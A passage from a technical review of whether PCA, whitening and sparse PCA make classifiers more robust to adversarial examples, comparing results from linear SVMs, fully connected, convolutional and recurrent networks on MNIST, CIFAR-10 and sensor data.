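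They worked out the effect for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies by the sign of w·x + b. Training an SVM minimises the squared length of w plus a penalty for training examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. If the SVM trains on Bx instead, and w still denotes its weights on the original pixels, the penalty keeps the same form. What changes is the cost of the weights, which becomes wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w when B is invertible. Writing cᵢ for the weight along principal component i and λᵢ for the variance there, the common choices of B compare as follows:

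| Preprocessing | Cost of the weights |
|---|---|
| None | Σ cᵢ² |
| PCA | Σ cᵢ² over the k leading components; all other weights must be zero |
| Anti-whitening, strength p | Σ cᵢ² / λᵢᵖ |
| Whitening | Σ λᵢ cᵢ² |

Bhagoji and colleagues also propose anti-whitening, which stretches the high-variance components further. The classifier can still use low-variance components, but with a larger penalty on its weights. Whitening, a standard preprocessing step, instead rescales every component to the same variance, so using low-variance components adds almost no weight penalty.

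Linear preprocessing can greatly change a classifier's robustness, in either direction, while barely changing its ordinary accuracy. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained an SVM on whitened MNIST images of 3s and 7s. It misclassified only 1.5% of test images, yet adversarial examples lay at a distance of around 10⁻¹⁸. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and the SVM relied heavily on those components. They note that a minimum-variance threshold would have prevented this.

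### Large weights on small variations

The main argument for PCA is that a classifier needs larger weights to give equal influence to components along which images vary less. Images typically differ from the average by about √λᵢ along component i, so a component with weight cᵢ contributes about cᵢ√λᵢ to the score. For two components to have the same influence, their weights must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a component with a hundredth of the spread needs a hundred times the weight.

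The smallest l2 perturbation that fools a linear classifier points along its weight vector w, so most of it goes into the components with the largest weights. PCA removes low-variance components, which carry a little information that the classifier could use only through large weights. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that removing these components hinders the attacker far more than it hurts the classifier.

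In a linear SVM trained on MNIST, many low-variance components had large weights, and the weights tended to fall as variance rose. The first principal component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it lies close to the line between the class averages. Training on the leading components alone removed most of the relationship between variance and weight.

The argument assumes that low-variance components are useful, but individually they may not be. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) rescaled each linear feature of the truck and frog photographs in CIFAR-10 to a variance of 1 and measured its correlation with the label. An attacker with an l2 limit of ε can reduce that correlation by ε/√λᵢ for principal component i, where λᵢ is the component's original variance, so the reduction is again larger when the variance is smaller. Individually, the low-variance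 components were both less robust and less useful than the others.

Goh added up the fragile components, giving each the sign that matched the label, and obtained a feature that was more useful than the individual components but still not robust. For example, if 100 uncorrelated components have equal variance and each has a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their sum has a correlation of 0.5. An attacker can still reduce the sum by ε/√λ, the same amount as for a single component.

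### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin had described a similar weakness geometrically. In their account, a flat boundary separates two classes whose images vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, z. If the boundary is tilted until it is almost parallel to the first direction, nearly every image stays on its original side because the images barely extend along z, but the boundary is now close to all of them.

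In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance is 1 in the first direction and 10⁻⁶ along z. Turning the weight vector towards z, from an angle of 9 degrees to 81 degrees, changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images but makes the typical distance to the boundary about six times smaller. If there is no variance along z, turning the vector this way changes no predictions, as with the leftover weights in Melamed's theorem.

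They measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. The angle between its weight vector and that of another classifier is the deviation angle, and a larger angle means stronger adversarial examples. This gives two cases that matter for PCA:

- Some tilt improves accuracy, because the low-variance direction helps to separate the classes. Tanay and Griffin call the resulting adversarial examples type 1.
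- Further tilt gains nothing, because another classifier with a smaller angle is at least as accurate. They call these adversarial examples type 2 and attribute them to overfitting.

Removing the second kind of tilt should cost no accuracy. Removing the first kind must cost some, at least for a linear classifier.

To see which kind of tilt occurs in practice, they trained SVMs on 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels. The three most weakly regularised SVMs put more of their weight on low-variance directions and had higher test error, so part of their tilt was useless.

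The SVM with the lowest test error had larger weights along directions with *more* variance, the opposite of what Bhagoji and colleagues found. Their SVM had a different task, telling all ten digits apart, and regularisation probably explains much of the remaining difference in results. Training therefore often, but not always, puts large weights on low-variance components. A well-regularised linear classifier may already have most of the benefit of PCA.

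None of these SVMs tilted towards the directions with no variance, so deleting those directions would have changed nothing. This agrees with the theorem on fully trained networks that Haldar and colleagues rely on.

Neural networks are harder to regularise in this way. Penalising weights works when the weights act directly on pixels, but in later layers the size of a weight is only weakly related to distances between images. Tanay and Griffin suspected that the adversarial examples of deep networks are of type 2 because their perturbations are faint, fine-grained and noise-like, as they are for overfitted SVMs. This resemblance is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the low-variance directions a network uses are useless.

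### What removing a fragile feature costs

To illustrate the trade-off for type 1, suppose two equally common classes differ in two independent, bell-shaped features along perpendicular directions in pixel space. Feature A has class averages of +1 and −1 and a spread (standard deviation within each class) of 1. Feature B has class averages of +0.05 and −0.05 and a spread of 0.01. B accounts for only about 0.1% of the total variance, but it separates the classes more reliably because its averages are five spreads from the midpoint, while A's are only one.

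The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its squared spread. The weights are 1 for A and 0.05/0.0001 = 500 for B. A typical image of the positive class, with A = 1 and B = 0.05, scores 1 + 25 = 26. The weight vector has a length of about 500, so the image is only about 26/500 = 0.052 from the boundary. This classifier makes about one error in six million images.

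Without B, the boundary is at A = 0 and the typical distance rises to 1, but accuracy falls to 84%. Which classifier is better depends on the size of the attack:

| l2 limit on the perturbation | Robust accuracy with A and B | Robust accuracy with A only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 82% |

PCA removes B only if k is small enough. A rule that keeps 99% of the variance would discard B, but accuracy would then drop by 16 points, and whoever built the classifier would probably raise k. Choosing k to preserve accuracy therefore tends to preserve any fragile feature that accuracy depends on.

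For a linear classifier, dropping low-variance components also raises the guaranteed minimum root-mean-square distance from the images to the boundary. If w has length 1 and lies in the span of the leading components, the data's variance along w is at least λₖ, the smallest eigenvalue kept, so this distance is at least √λₖ wherever the boundary is. In the example, the minimum rises from 0.05 to 1.4.

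A neural network has no such minimum, because its boundary can bend. A network that receives only the first principal component could still switch between classes many times along it, which would put a boundary close to every image. A network trained on the same components as a linear classifier may therefore lack the gain that PCA guarantees for the linear one.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for features like B in CIFAR-10. They projected the photographs onto different sets of principal components, mapped them back to pixels and trained two convolutional networks on each set. One was a standard network, and the other was built so that its output can never change by more than its input does. This limit makes it possible to guarantee that perturbations up to a given size won't change the network's answer. They used an l2 size of 36/255,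 or about 0.14.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy of the standard network | Guaranteed robust accuracy of the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 resemble feature B. They hold only 2% of the variance but are enough for 85% accuracy, and the robust network could not use them. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, gave a standard network 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. This is evidence against the idea that low-variance directions only cause overfitting.

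Without the low-variance components, the standard network lost only three points of accuracy, a smaller drop than in the example. The leading components evidently carry much of the same information about the label. But removing the low-variance components did not help the robust network, whose figure went from 62% to 61%. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, which would fit this result. If training for robustness already does what PCA does, adding PCA should help little. Prach and Lampert did not attack the standard network trained on components 1 to 512, so the table doesn't show whether PCA alone would have made it robust.

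They also proved that removing a fragile feature can leave nothing learnable. In their construction, each input is a string of +1s and −1s followed by one tiny number whose sign gives the label. The string also determines the label, but through an arbitrary rule with no pattern. A robust classifier exists, because the rule could be written out as a table. But with 50,000 training examples and a string of only 22 values, no learning method can achieve an average robust accuracy of 51%. Deleting the tiny number would reduce ordinary accuracy to about the same level. Real images are far less extreme, but the proof shows that discarding fragile features doesn't guarantee that a network will find robust ones.

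### Dense components and l∞ attacks

The examples so far limit the l2 size of the perturbation. Under an l∞ limit, the number of pixels each component involves also matters. If v is a component of length 1, changing every pixel by up to ε can move the image along v by at most ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The attacker reaches this maximum by changing each pixel by ε with the same sign as the matching entry of v, just as FGSM uses the signs of the gradient's entries.

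If a unit-length component v has s non-zero entries, ‖v‖₁ is at most √s, with equality when those entries have the same magnitude. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can move an image along v by at most 0.1‖v‖₁. For an image with 784 pixels, that is up to 2.8 if v is dense, but only about 0.62 if v has 39 non-zero entries. Ordinary principal components are usually dense, so an l∞ attacker can move an image far along them.

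*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) calculates how a projection changes an attack on a whole linear classifier with weights w. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can change the score by up to ε‖w‖₁ without a projection, and by up to ε‖Pw‖₁ with a projection P that the attacker knows about. The paper models the weights as random and shows that an attacker unaware of the projection keeps only about k/D of the original effect when the projection keeps k of D dimensions, which is about 5% for 40 dimensions out of 784.

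A comparable guarantee against an informed attacker requires directions with small l1 norms, such as wavelets that each cover a small patch of the image. Dense principal components don't meet this condition. For normally distributed random weights, the informed attacker can keep up to √(k/D), or 23%, of the effect. These figures are only a rough guide to PCA because trained weights are not random, and because the method of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues keeps the largest coefficients of each image, so the subspace differs between images.

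Sparse PCA looks for high-variance components with few non-zero entries, usually by adding a separate sparsity penalty. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) instead builds worst-case perturbations into the PCA objective, which produces sparse components without that penalty.

But sparse components don't always reduce the attacker's total effect. If 20 components each use a different set of 39 pixels, the attacker can move the image by 0.62 along all of them at once, for a combined l2 shift of 0.62 × √20 = 2.8, the same as for one dense component. Sparsity therefore helps a classifier that depends on one or two of these components, but not one that spreads its weight evenly over all 20.

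The robustness of a classifier that uses a projection depends on the largest l2 shift that an l∞ perturbation of size 1 can cause within the subspace. Awasthi and colleagues show that this shift lies between √k and √D, where k is the dimension of the subspace and D is the dimension of the input. With a method based partly on sparse PCA, they found a 600-dimensional subspace for CIFAR-10 where it was at most 30.2, close to the minimum of 24.5 and well below the 55.4 that applies without a projection. However, they measured perturbations by the change to each spatial frequency rather than each pixel, so these figures don't carry over to the usual l∞ attacks.

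### Certificates for PCA and sparse PCA

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, turned this arithmetic into certificates, which are guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. Their linear classifier computes the score uᵀWx + b. The rows of W are the components, from PCA or sparse PCA, and u holds the weights on them. Let m be the image's margin, the score multiplied by +1 or −1 so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. The prediction cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

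l∞: m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁  and  l2: m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂

With more than two classes, the same formula gives a limit for the predicted class against each other class, and the smallest of these is the certified limit. The certificates are exact because a perturbation just above the limit in the worst direction changes the prediction, if it keeps the pixels within their permitted range. Computing them requires no attack, so a weak attack can't make the classifier seem more robust than it is.

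Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity shrinks both denominators and so enlarges both guarantees. This is plausible for the l∞ certificate, but sparsity doesn't guarantee it. They bound ‖Wᵀu‖₁ by summing the lengths of the pixels' columns in W. Setting entries to zero shortens some columns, but every row must still have length 1, so the remaining entries grow. If the components together cover all the pixels evenly, the bound is no lower than for dense PCA, as with the 20 separate components above.

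The argument fails for the l2 certificate. PCA's components are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂, however dense the components are. The components of sparse PCA also have length 1 in the paper's definition, but they need not be perpendicular, and where they overlap they can amplify a perturbation. The upper bound that Steunou and colleagues use is therefore never lower for sparse PCA than for PCA. They also report better results for sparse PCA under l2 attacks, which their theory does not explain.

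A smaller denominator helps only if the margin doesn't shrink with it. Sparse components capture less variance than the same number of ordinary principal components, so the classes may end up closer together. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates depend on the margin and report that margins stayed competitive in their experiments.

Those experiments used a network with two hidden layers, to which the exact certificates do not apply. For a network, the theory gives only an upper bound on how far the output can move. This bound is the product of the perturbation's size, the most that W can stretch it, and the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the network can stretch any change in its input. When perturbations are measured in the l2 norm, PCA's stretching factor is exactly 1, so for a given perturbation size the bound depends only on the Lipschitz constant,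 which ordinary training does nothing to keep small.

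## PCA with fully connected networks under white-box attack

PCA guarantees a minimum typical distance to the decision boundary for linear classifiers but not for neural networks, so experiments are needed to determine whether networks benefit. The results most favourable to PCA come from fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the main tests, the attacker knows about the projection and computes gradients through it.

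### A linear classifier and a small network on MNIST

Bhagoji and colleagues began with a linear SVM. The same kind of formula that gives exact certificates for linear classifiers also gives the best white-box attack on the SVM. The attacker pushes the image straight across the nearest boundary between the true digit and another digit. No smaller l2 perturbation can fool the SVM, so neither gradient masking nor a weak attack can explain a gain in robustness in this test.

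Without PCA, an l2 perturbation of 0.16 fooled the SVM on half of the test images. Training on the 80 leading components raised the required perturbation to 0.95, about six times as much, and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 91.5% to 90.6%. With a perturbation of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99% of images without PCA and on 20% with it. Keeping fewer than about 60 components reduced ordinary accuracy further but added essentially no robustness.

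Stronger regularisation may have achieved some of this gain without PCA. Tanay and Griffin had found that it alone can move a linear boundary much further from the images, but the published trade-off between accuracy and robustness uses a single regularisation strength. Bhagoji and colleagues did try adversarial training on the SVM, but it hardly helped. Their method also improved robustness less on data other than images. For an SVM that recognised activities such as walking from smartphone sensors, it raised the perturbation needed for 90% of attacks to succeed from 0.65 to 0.93 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

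They then trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. With 40 principal components, its accuracy on unperturbed images was 96.7%, compared with 97.5% without PCA. They attacked it with FGSM, an FGSM variant that takes one step of a fixed l2 length along the gradient, and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| White-box attack | Size of perturbation | Success without PCA | Success with 40 components |
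|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | l2, 1.0 | 41% | 17% |
| One gradient step | l2, 1.5 | 72% | 39% |
| FGSM | l∞, 0.05 | 42% | 10% |
| FGSM | l∞, 0.11 | 92% | 49% |
| Carlini-Wagner | l2, 1.0 | 65% | 29.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | l2, 1.5 | 90% | 64% |

The Carlini-Wagner rows are the most informative because that attack succeeded on many images where a single gradient step failed. The success rates count only images the network originally classified correctly. Converted to robust accuracy, they show a rise from about 34% to 68% at an l2 size of 1.0, and from about 10% to 35% at 1.5.

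PCA made this network clearly more robust, but helped it much less than it helped the SVM. The perturbation size needed for the Carlini-Wagner attack to succeed on 90% of images rose by 44%, from 1.5 to 2.16. We would expect a smaller gain if a network's decision boundary can bend towards the images within the retained components. The network also had less to gain because it was already far harder to fool than the SVM.

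The improvement was somewhat larger under the l∞ limit, where FGSM needed about twice the perturbation to reach a 90% success rate (0.23, up from 0.11). The black border around the digits may be part of the reason. The l∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change border pixels and still change the others by the full amount, and a network without PCA may have leftover weights on the border pixels. The leading components give the border almost no weight, so PCA removes most of those changes before they reach the network.

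The same defence looked far stronger against attackers who did not know about the projection. Bhagoji and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the original SVM and tried them on the SVM with 80 components. At an l2 size of 1.0, the success rate fell from 100% to 3.4%. Such an attacker needed a perturbation 25 times larger than without the defence to fool the classifier on 60% of the images, whereas an informed attacker needed one 6 times larger. For neural networks, they computed adversarial examples on the small network and tried them on a larger one with three hidden layers. At an l2 size of 1.5, PCA cut the success rate from 51% to 13%.

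The two kinds of test also suggest keeping different numbers of components. The unaware attacker's success rate on the SVM was 57% with 331 components, 5.9% with 100 and 1.4% with 10, which suggests cutting the number drastically. Against the informed attacker, reducing the number had stopped helping by 60 to 80 components.

### The choice of directions

These results do not yet show that the benefit comes from having fewer dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues also tested anti-whitening, which penalises the use of low-variance components but keeps all 784 dimensions, and it did about as well as PCA with 40 components. With a strength of 2, anti-whitening cut the success rate of the one-step l2 attack to 17% at 1.0 and 34% at 1.5, compared with 17% and 39% for PCA. Its ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher, at 97.3%. Bhagoji and colleagues report this comparison only for the one-step attack,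 which misses many adversarial examples, so the small advantage over PCA may not hold against a stronger attack.

This result fits Melamed and colleagues' version of the redundancy explanation, in which large weights on unused dimensions make the network vulnerable. If so, penalizing those weights should work about as well as removing the dimensions. The result fits less well with any account in which the number of input dimensions matters by itself.

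A better-controlled experiment points the same way. In 2022, Al-Najjar and Megyeri, in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, compared four kinds of first layer, each of which passes on at most m independent numbers:

- a projection that the network learns during ordinary training
- a random projection that stays fixed
- PCA, with the m numbers as input to the rest of the network
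- PCA followed by reconstruction of the image

The networks had zero, one, two or four hidden layers of 256 units after this layer, and those with zero were linear classifiers. The researchers trained each version on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for seven values of m and attacked it with PGD, limiting the perturbation to an l∞ size of 0.1, an l2 size of 1 or an l1 size of 10. The l1 size is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Each attack took 100 steps and started again from ten random points, which makes it much more thorough than a single gradient step.

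Under ordinary training, both PCA versions were more robust than both controls in all three norms. PCA lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat when m was small, but by less in networks with more hidden layers.

The learned projection is the important control because it reduces the image to m numbers, as PCA does, and so also leaves the attacker only m directions to work with. A network with a learned projection was still more vulnerable than one with PCA, presumably because ordinary training can produce a projection that keeps fragile directions. The benefit of PCA must therefore come from which directions it keeps rather than how many.

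The random projection is a less fair comparison, although it removes the same number of dimensions. Al-Najjar and Megyeri drew the entries of its matrix from a normal distribution with variance 1/m, which on average preserves the length of an image. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies entirely in the span of the random directions, and the projection then lengthens it by a factor of roughly √(784/m), or about 3.8 for m = 53. PCA never lengthens a perturbation. A random projection can therefore make a classifier easier to attack, so PCA's advantage over it is weak evidence that PCA is better than no projection.

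Robustness peaked at an intermediate m, most visibly on Fashion-MNIST, as the trade-off between losing information and keeping fragile components would suggest. The best m for Fashion-MNIST is hard to determine precisely because the tested values (2, 4, 6, 16, 65, 319 and 619) were far apart at the upper end.

The share of variance is not a reliable guide to it either. Al-Najjar and Megyeri chose these values to keep between 75% and 99.9% of the variance, but they describe computing the components from raw pixel values, without first subtracting the average image. Part of what they count as variance is then probably the average image itself. This would explain why they needed only 103 components for 95% of the variance of MNIST, when Melamed and colleagues needed 153. Using the same percentage as another study may therefore give a quite different number of components.

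Even the best networks in this experiment were not very robust. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy under the l∞ attack stayed below 30% for every version with ordinary training.

### Sparse components

Steunou and colleagues' certificates for linear classifiers suggest that sparse components have an advantage under l∞ attacks. To test this idea on networks, they compared ordinary and sparse PCA on MNIST and a simplified version of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale photographs, with 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels. The network had two hidden layers and received between 100 and 200 components.

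On MNIST, under FGSM with an l∞ limit of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a limit of 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider under PGD with 40 steps. Accuracy was lower on the photographs, but sparse PCA was again clearly more accurate than ordinary PCA. Keeping more components improved accuracy on clean images and slightly reduced robustness, which is consistent with the trade-off in the other two studies.

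None of the reported comparisons includes a network without a projection, so the trial can show that sparse PCA is more robust than ordinary PCA, but not that either is more robust than using no projection. This omission matters most for the photographs, because they are the only natural images in this group of experiments. A baseline from another study would not be a fair comparison, because the networks and their training differ.

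The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Steunou and colleagues tried the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Sparse PCA had only a slight lead under this attack on the photographs. The sparse projection may make gradients less useful for guiding an attack, in which case the white-box results overstate the advantage. Or the Square Attack, limited to 5,000 queries per image, may have been too weak to reveal a real difference.

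The l2 results are less informative than the l∞ results because the l2 perturbations were so small. The attack strength ranged from 0.01 to 0.20 under both norms. An l2 perturbation of 0.20 is equivalent in size to changing one pixel by a fifth of its range, and Bhagoji and colleagues needed l2 perturbations of 1.0 or more to fool even a network without PCA on most images.

### PCA combined with adversarial training

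If PCA removes a weakness that adversarial training leaves in place, the two together should do better than adversarial training alone. Al-Najjar and Megyeri tested this by training their networks on PGD examples with an l∞ limit of 0.1.

The networks were adversarially trained only on l∞ attacks. PCA improved their robust accuracy against l1 and l2 attacks but left it about the same against l∞ attacks. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists all three norms as improved under adversarial training. A fairer reading is that adversarial training had already provided whatever robustness PCA could offer against l∞ attacks, and that PCA still helped against attacks not used in training.

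*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, by Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, reports a less favourable result for an unusual kind of network, the deep linearly gated network. In an ordinary ReLU network, each unit passes on a value and also acts as a switch that is off for negative inputs. A deep linearly gated network separates these two roles. One part is entirely linear and computes from the image which switches are on. The other part receives the same constant input for every image, so the image affects its output only through the switches. To change the prediction, an attacker has to flip some switches, and each switch flips where the image crosses a flat boundary in pixel space.

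The three researchers put a PCA projection inside the network, where the attacker could take it into account, and varied the share of variance it kept from 50% upwards. They also widened every layer to make up for the capacity lost with the discarded dimensions, since adversarial training needs large networks to work well. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, PCA markedly lowered the ordinary and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, and it harmed them more than it harmed networks with ordinary training.

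This is evidence against a general benefit from PCA, but the baseline was weak. At an l∞ limit of 0.3, the adversarially trained network for MNIST had a robust accuracy of 49.8% and classified only 66.4% of unaltered digits correctly. Bhagoji's linear SVM classified 91.5% of unaltered digits correctly, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy above 89%. The gated networks also had very steep switches, which are almost fully on or off except close to their boundaries. Away from those boundaries, the gradient that both PGD and adversarial training depend on is close to zero.

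The explanation that Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar propose is not convincing. They infer that PCA and adversarial training have conflicting aims, because PCA minimises the distance from the data to a flat surface, whereas adversarial training pushes the boundaries of the switches away from the data. But the surface in PCA is the subspace it projects onto, and minimising the distance to that subspace doesn't bring an image any closer to a boundary that crosses it. If a boundary's weight vector lies within the retained subspace, the projection doesn't change any image's distance from that boundary.

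They also found that the weight vectors of the switches resembled the leading components less after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This may not contradict the conjecture that adversarial training turns boundaries away from low-variance directions, because they measured resemblance with an inner product that isn't divided by the length of the weight vector. Shorter weight vectors would look less similar to the components even if they pointed in the same direction.

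The two studies of adversarial training may disagree because their attackers had different limits. With a limit of 0.1, Al-Najjar and Megyeri found that PCA did not reduce accuracy. With a limit of 0.3, a network for MNIST might need to threshold the pixels. Most pixels of a digit are almost black or almost white, so a network can undo moderate changes by treating every pixel below some threshold as black and every pixel above it as white. PCA makes this much harder because it mixes hundreds of pixels before the network receives them. Neither study tested this explanation.

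### How close the adversarial examples remain

Whether these gains matter in practice depends on how large the perturbations are after PCA. A perturbation with an l2 size of 1 could turn a single pixel from black to white or change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each. In Bhagoji and colleagues' pictures of a digit under FGSM, the change first becomes visible at about 0.15 per pixel.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports a median l2 distance of 1.1 for an undefended convolutional network under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and describes the adversarial examples as almost imperceptible. This result is a useful comparison for Bhagoji's classifiers, although the attacks differ.

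| Classifier for MNIST | l2 perturbation that fools half the images |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.16 |
| Linear SVM, 80 components | 0.95 |
| Small fully connected network | below 1.0 |
| Small fully connected network, 40 components | between 1.0 and 1.5 |
| Undefended convolutional network | 1.1 |

The SVM's sixfold gain therefore left it slightly less robust than an undefended convolutional network. The small network with PCA was about as robust as the convolutional network, or slightly more so. In Carlini and Wagner's own rerun, a fully connected network with 25 components was nearly three times as robust as one with all 784, but still less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network.

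Unused dimensions also don't easily explain the remaining vulnerability. The network with 40 components cannot respond to anything outside them, so the attacker used only those 40 directions to fool it on 64% of images at an l2 size of 1.5. Haldar and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic dimension of MNIST is between 13 and 38. If those estimates are right, the projection reduced the dimension gap from about 750 or more to fewer than 30, yet the perturbation needed to fool 90% of the images rose by less than 50%. If the higher estimates from diffusion models are more accurate, 40 components are too few to capture all the ways in which digits vary, and the projection had already removed some of that variation.

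## PCA with convolutional and recurrent networks under white-box attack

Fully connected networks are a poor guide to whether PCA protects image classifiers in practice, because people normally use convolutional networks for images. Only a few researchers have put PCA in front of a convolutional network and attacked it with full knowledge of the projection. On MNIST they found little or no gain in robustness. There is little evidence for colour photographs, and most of it is indirect.

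### Holding the architecture fixed

Carlini and Wagner ran the clearest experiment in 2017, when they rebuilt the defence of Bhagoji and colleagues. They trained the same small fully connected network on MNIST 26 times, keeping between 9 and 784 principal components. They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each network, including its PCA projection, and recorded the mean l2 distortion. Their attacks were targeted, so the network had to give a particular wrong label. This usually takes a larger perturbation than causing any mistake, so their distortions are not directly comparable with Bhagoji's.

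The version with all 784 components is a good baseline. It receives the same information as a network that reads pixels, only along different axes, so its disadvantage can't come from the change of axes.

Mean distortion was highest with 25 components, at nearly three times its value with 784. Using fewer than 25 lowered accuracy and made the network easier to fool. The peak therefore falls about where the network starts to lose information it needs. It also falls within the range of 13 to 38 that Haldar and colleagues estimated for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, but 26 networks on one dataset are too few to tell which of these explains the peak.

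An undefended convolutional network was more accurate, at 99.5%, and almost any standard convolutional network was harder to fool than the best network with PCA. If Carlini and Wagner's figure of 2.05 for an undefended network on MNIST applies here, fooling the fully connected network took a mean distortion below about 2 with 25 components and below about 0.7 with all components. Switching to convolution would have improved a digit classifier's robustness more than adding PCA.

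That comparison changes both the architecture and the projection. Carlini and Wagner therefore also trained a convolutional network on digits that had been projected and reconstructed, which blurs them slightly. The network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no more robust to attack than an undefended convolutional network trained on the original digits.

The networks are meant to differ only in the projection, so the comparison is a good test of the projection's effect alone. For a convolutional network on MNIST, discarding most of the dimensions did not make the nearest adversarial examples any more distant. Gradient masking can't explain this, because it would have made the projected network look more robust than it was.

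The result could still have come about in two ways. The original network may already have been most vulnerable along the leading components, so PCA removed nothing the attacker needed. Or it may have been vulnerable along low-variance components, and the new network, trained without them, may have come to depend on equally fragile patterns in what was left. Comparing two separately trained networks doesn't show which of these happened. Either way, the result is harder to reconcile with the redundancy explanation than the results on fully connected networks, where removing dimensions at least helped.

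The evidence for this result is also limited. Carlini and Wagner report it in words, without a mean distortion for the projected convolutional network, so "no more robust" could describe a small change in either direction. They used one dataset and one attack, which measured perturbations in the l2 norm. In Bhagoji's trials on a fully connected network, PCA helped more under an l∞ limit than under an l2 limit, so a convolutional network might show a gain under an l∞ limit that this test would miss. Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that defences of this type "are not effective" goes further than one experiment on digits can support.

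### Lost local information

Bhagoji and colleagues had already tried PCA with a convolutional network, which had four convolutional layers (two with 32 filters and two with 64) followed by two fully connected layers of 200 units. Without a defence, it classified 98.91% of MNIST test digits correctly. They write that PCA brought "only marginal security improvement" for this network, but they don't give success rates or say how many components they kept. The other group that found PCA does little for a convolutional network on MNIST also published no figures.

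Their explanation is that PCA probably reduces the local information that convolutional layers use. A first-layer filter responds to local patterns such as the edge of a stroke, whereas a leading component usually covers much of the image. When a digit is made up of only a few dozen such components, each pixel's value depends on the rest of the digit, and sharp edges and small gaps blur.

As this predicts, accuracy fell in Carlini and Wagner's test, from about 99.5% to 99%, which roughly doubles the number of errors. But a network that still classifies 99% of digits correctly has kept nearly all the information it needs.

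Lost information also explains mistakes on ordinary images better than it explains a missing gain in robustness. The fully connected networks lost the same information. An image reconstructed from 25 components contains exactly the same information as the 25 numbers, and the fully connected network that received those numbers became nearly three times as robust. Losing information could still reduce robustness, because a projection never moves two images further apart and so tends to bring the classes closer together, and a network whose input lacks sharp edges may rely on fainter cues. But to explain the missing gain, the loss would have to harm convolutional networks in particular, and neither group tested this.

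A simpler possibility is that convolutional networks mostly lack the weakness that PCA removes. PCA removes the effect of a fully connected network's leftover weights on unused pixels. A convolutional network has no separate weights for those pixels, and every filter in its first layer is trained on the strokes of the digits. This would also explain why undefended convolutional networks were harder to fool.

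Convolution can't protect a network completely, though. Haldar and colleagues made a convolutional network more vulnerable by adding a grey border to MNIST digits. Perhaps MNIST's own border is too narrow for removing it to help much. A small gain would fit Bhagoji's "marginal" improvement, and it could easily go unnoticed in Carlini and Wagner's result, which they describe only in words.

### A recurrent network on sensor recordings

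Alemany and Pissinou tested whether PCA would help a small recurrent network trained to recognise activities from body-sensor data. The data came from one person doing 12 activities, with 22 measurements at each of 160,860 moments. They attacked the network with an l∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, again with full knowledge of the defence. Besides PCA, they tried keeping a subset of the original sensor channels.

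The table gives two measures of robustness. One is the perturbation at which 30% of attacks succeeded, and a larger value means more robustness. The other is the change in robustness relative to no dimensionality reduction, at a perturbation limit of 0.80.

| Reduction | Numbers kept | Ordinary accuracy | Perturbation for 30% success | Change in robustness at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 97.93% | 0.51 | – |
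| PCA | 18 | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% |
| PCA | 11 | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% |
| PCA | 6 | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% |
| Highest-variance channels | 11 | 91.32% | 0.15 | −65.85% |
| Channels chosen by a random forest | 9 | 96.11% | 0.13 | −31.71% |

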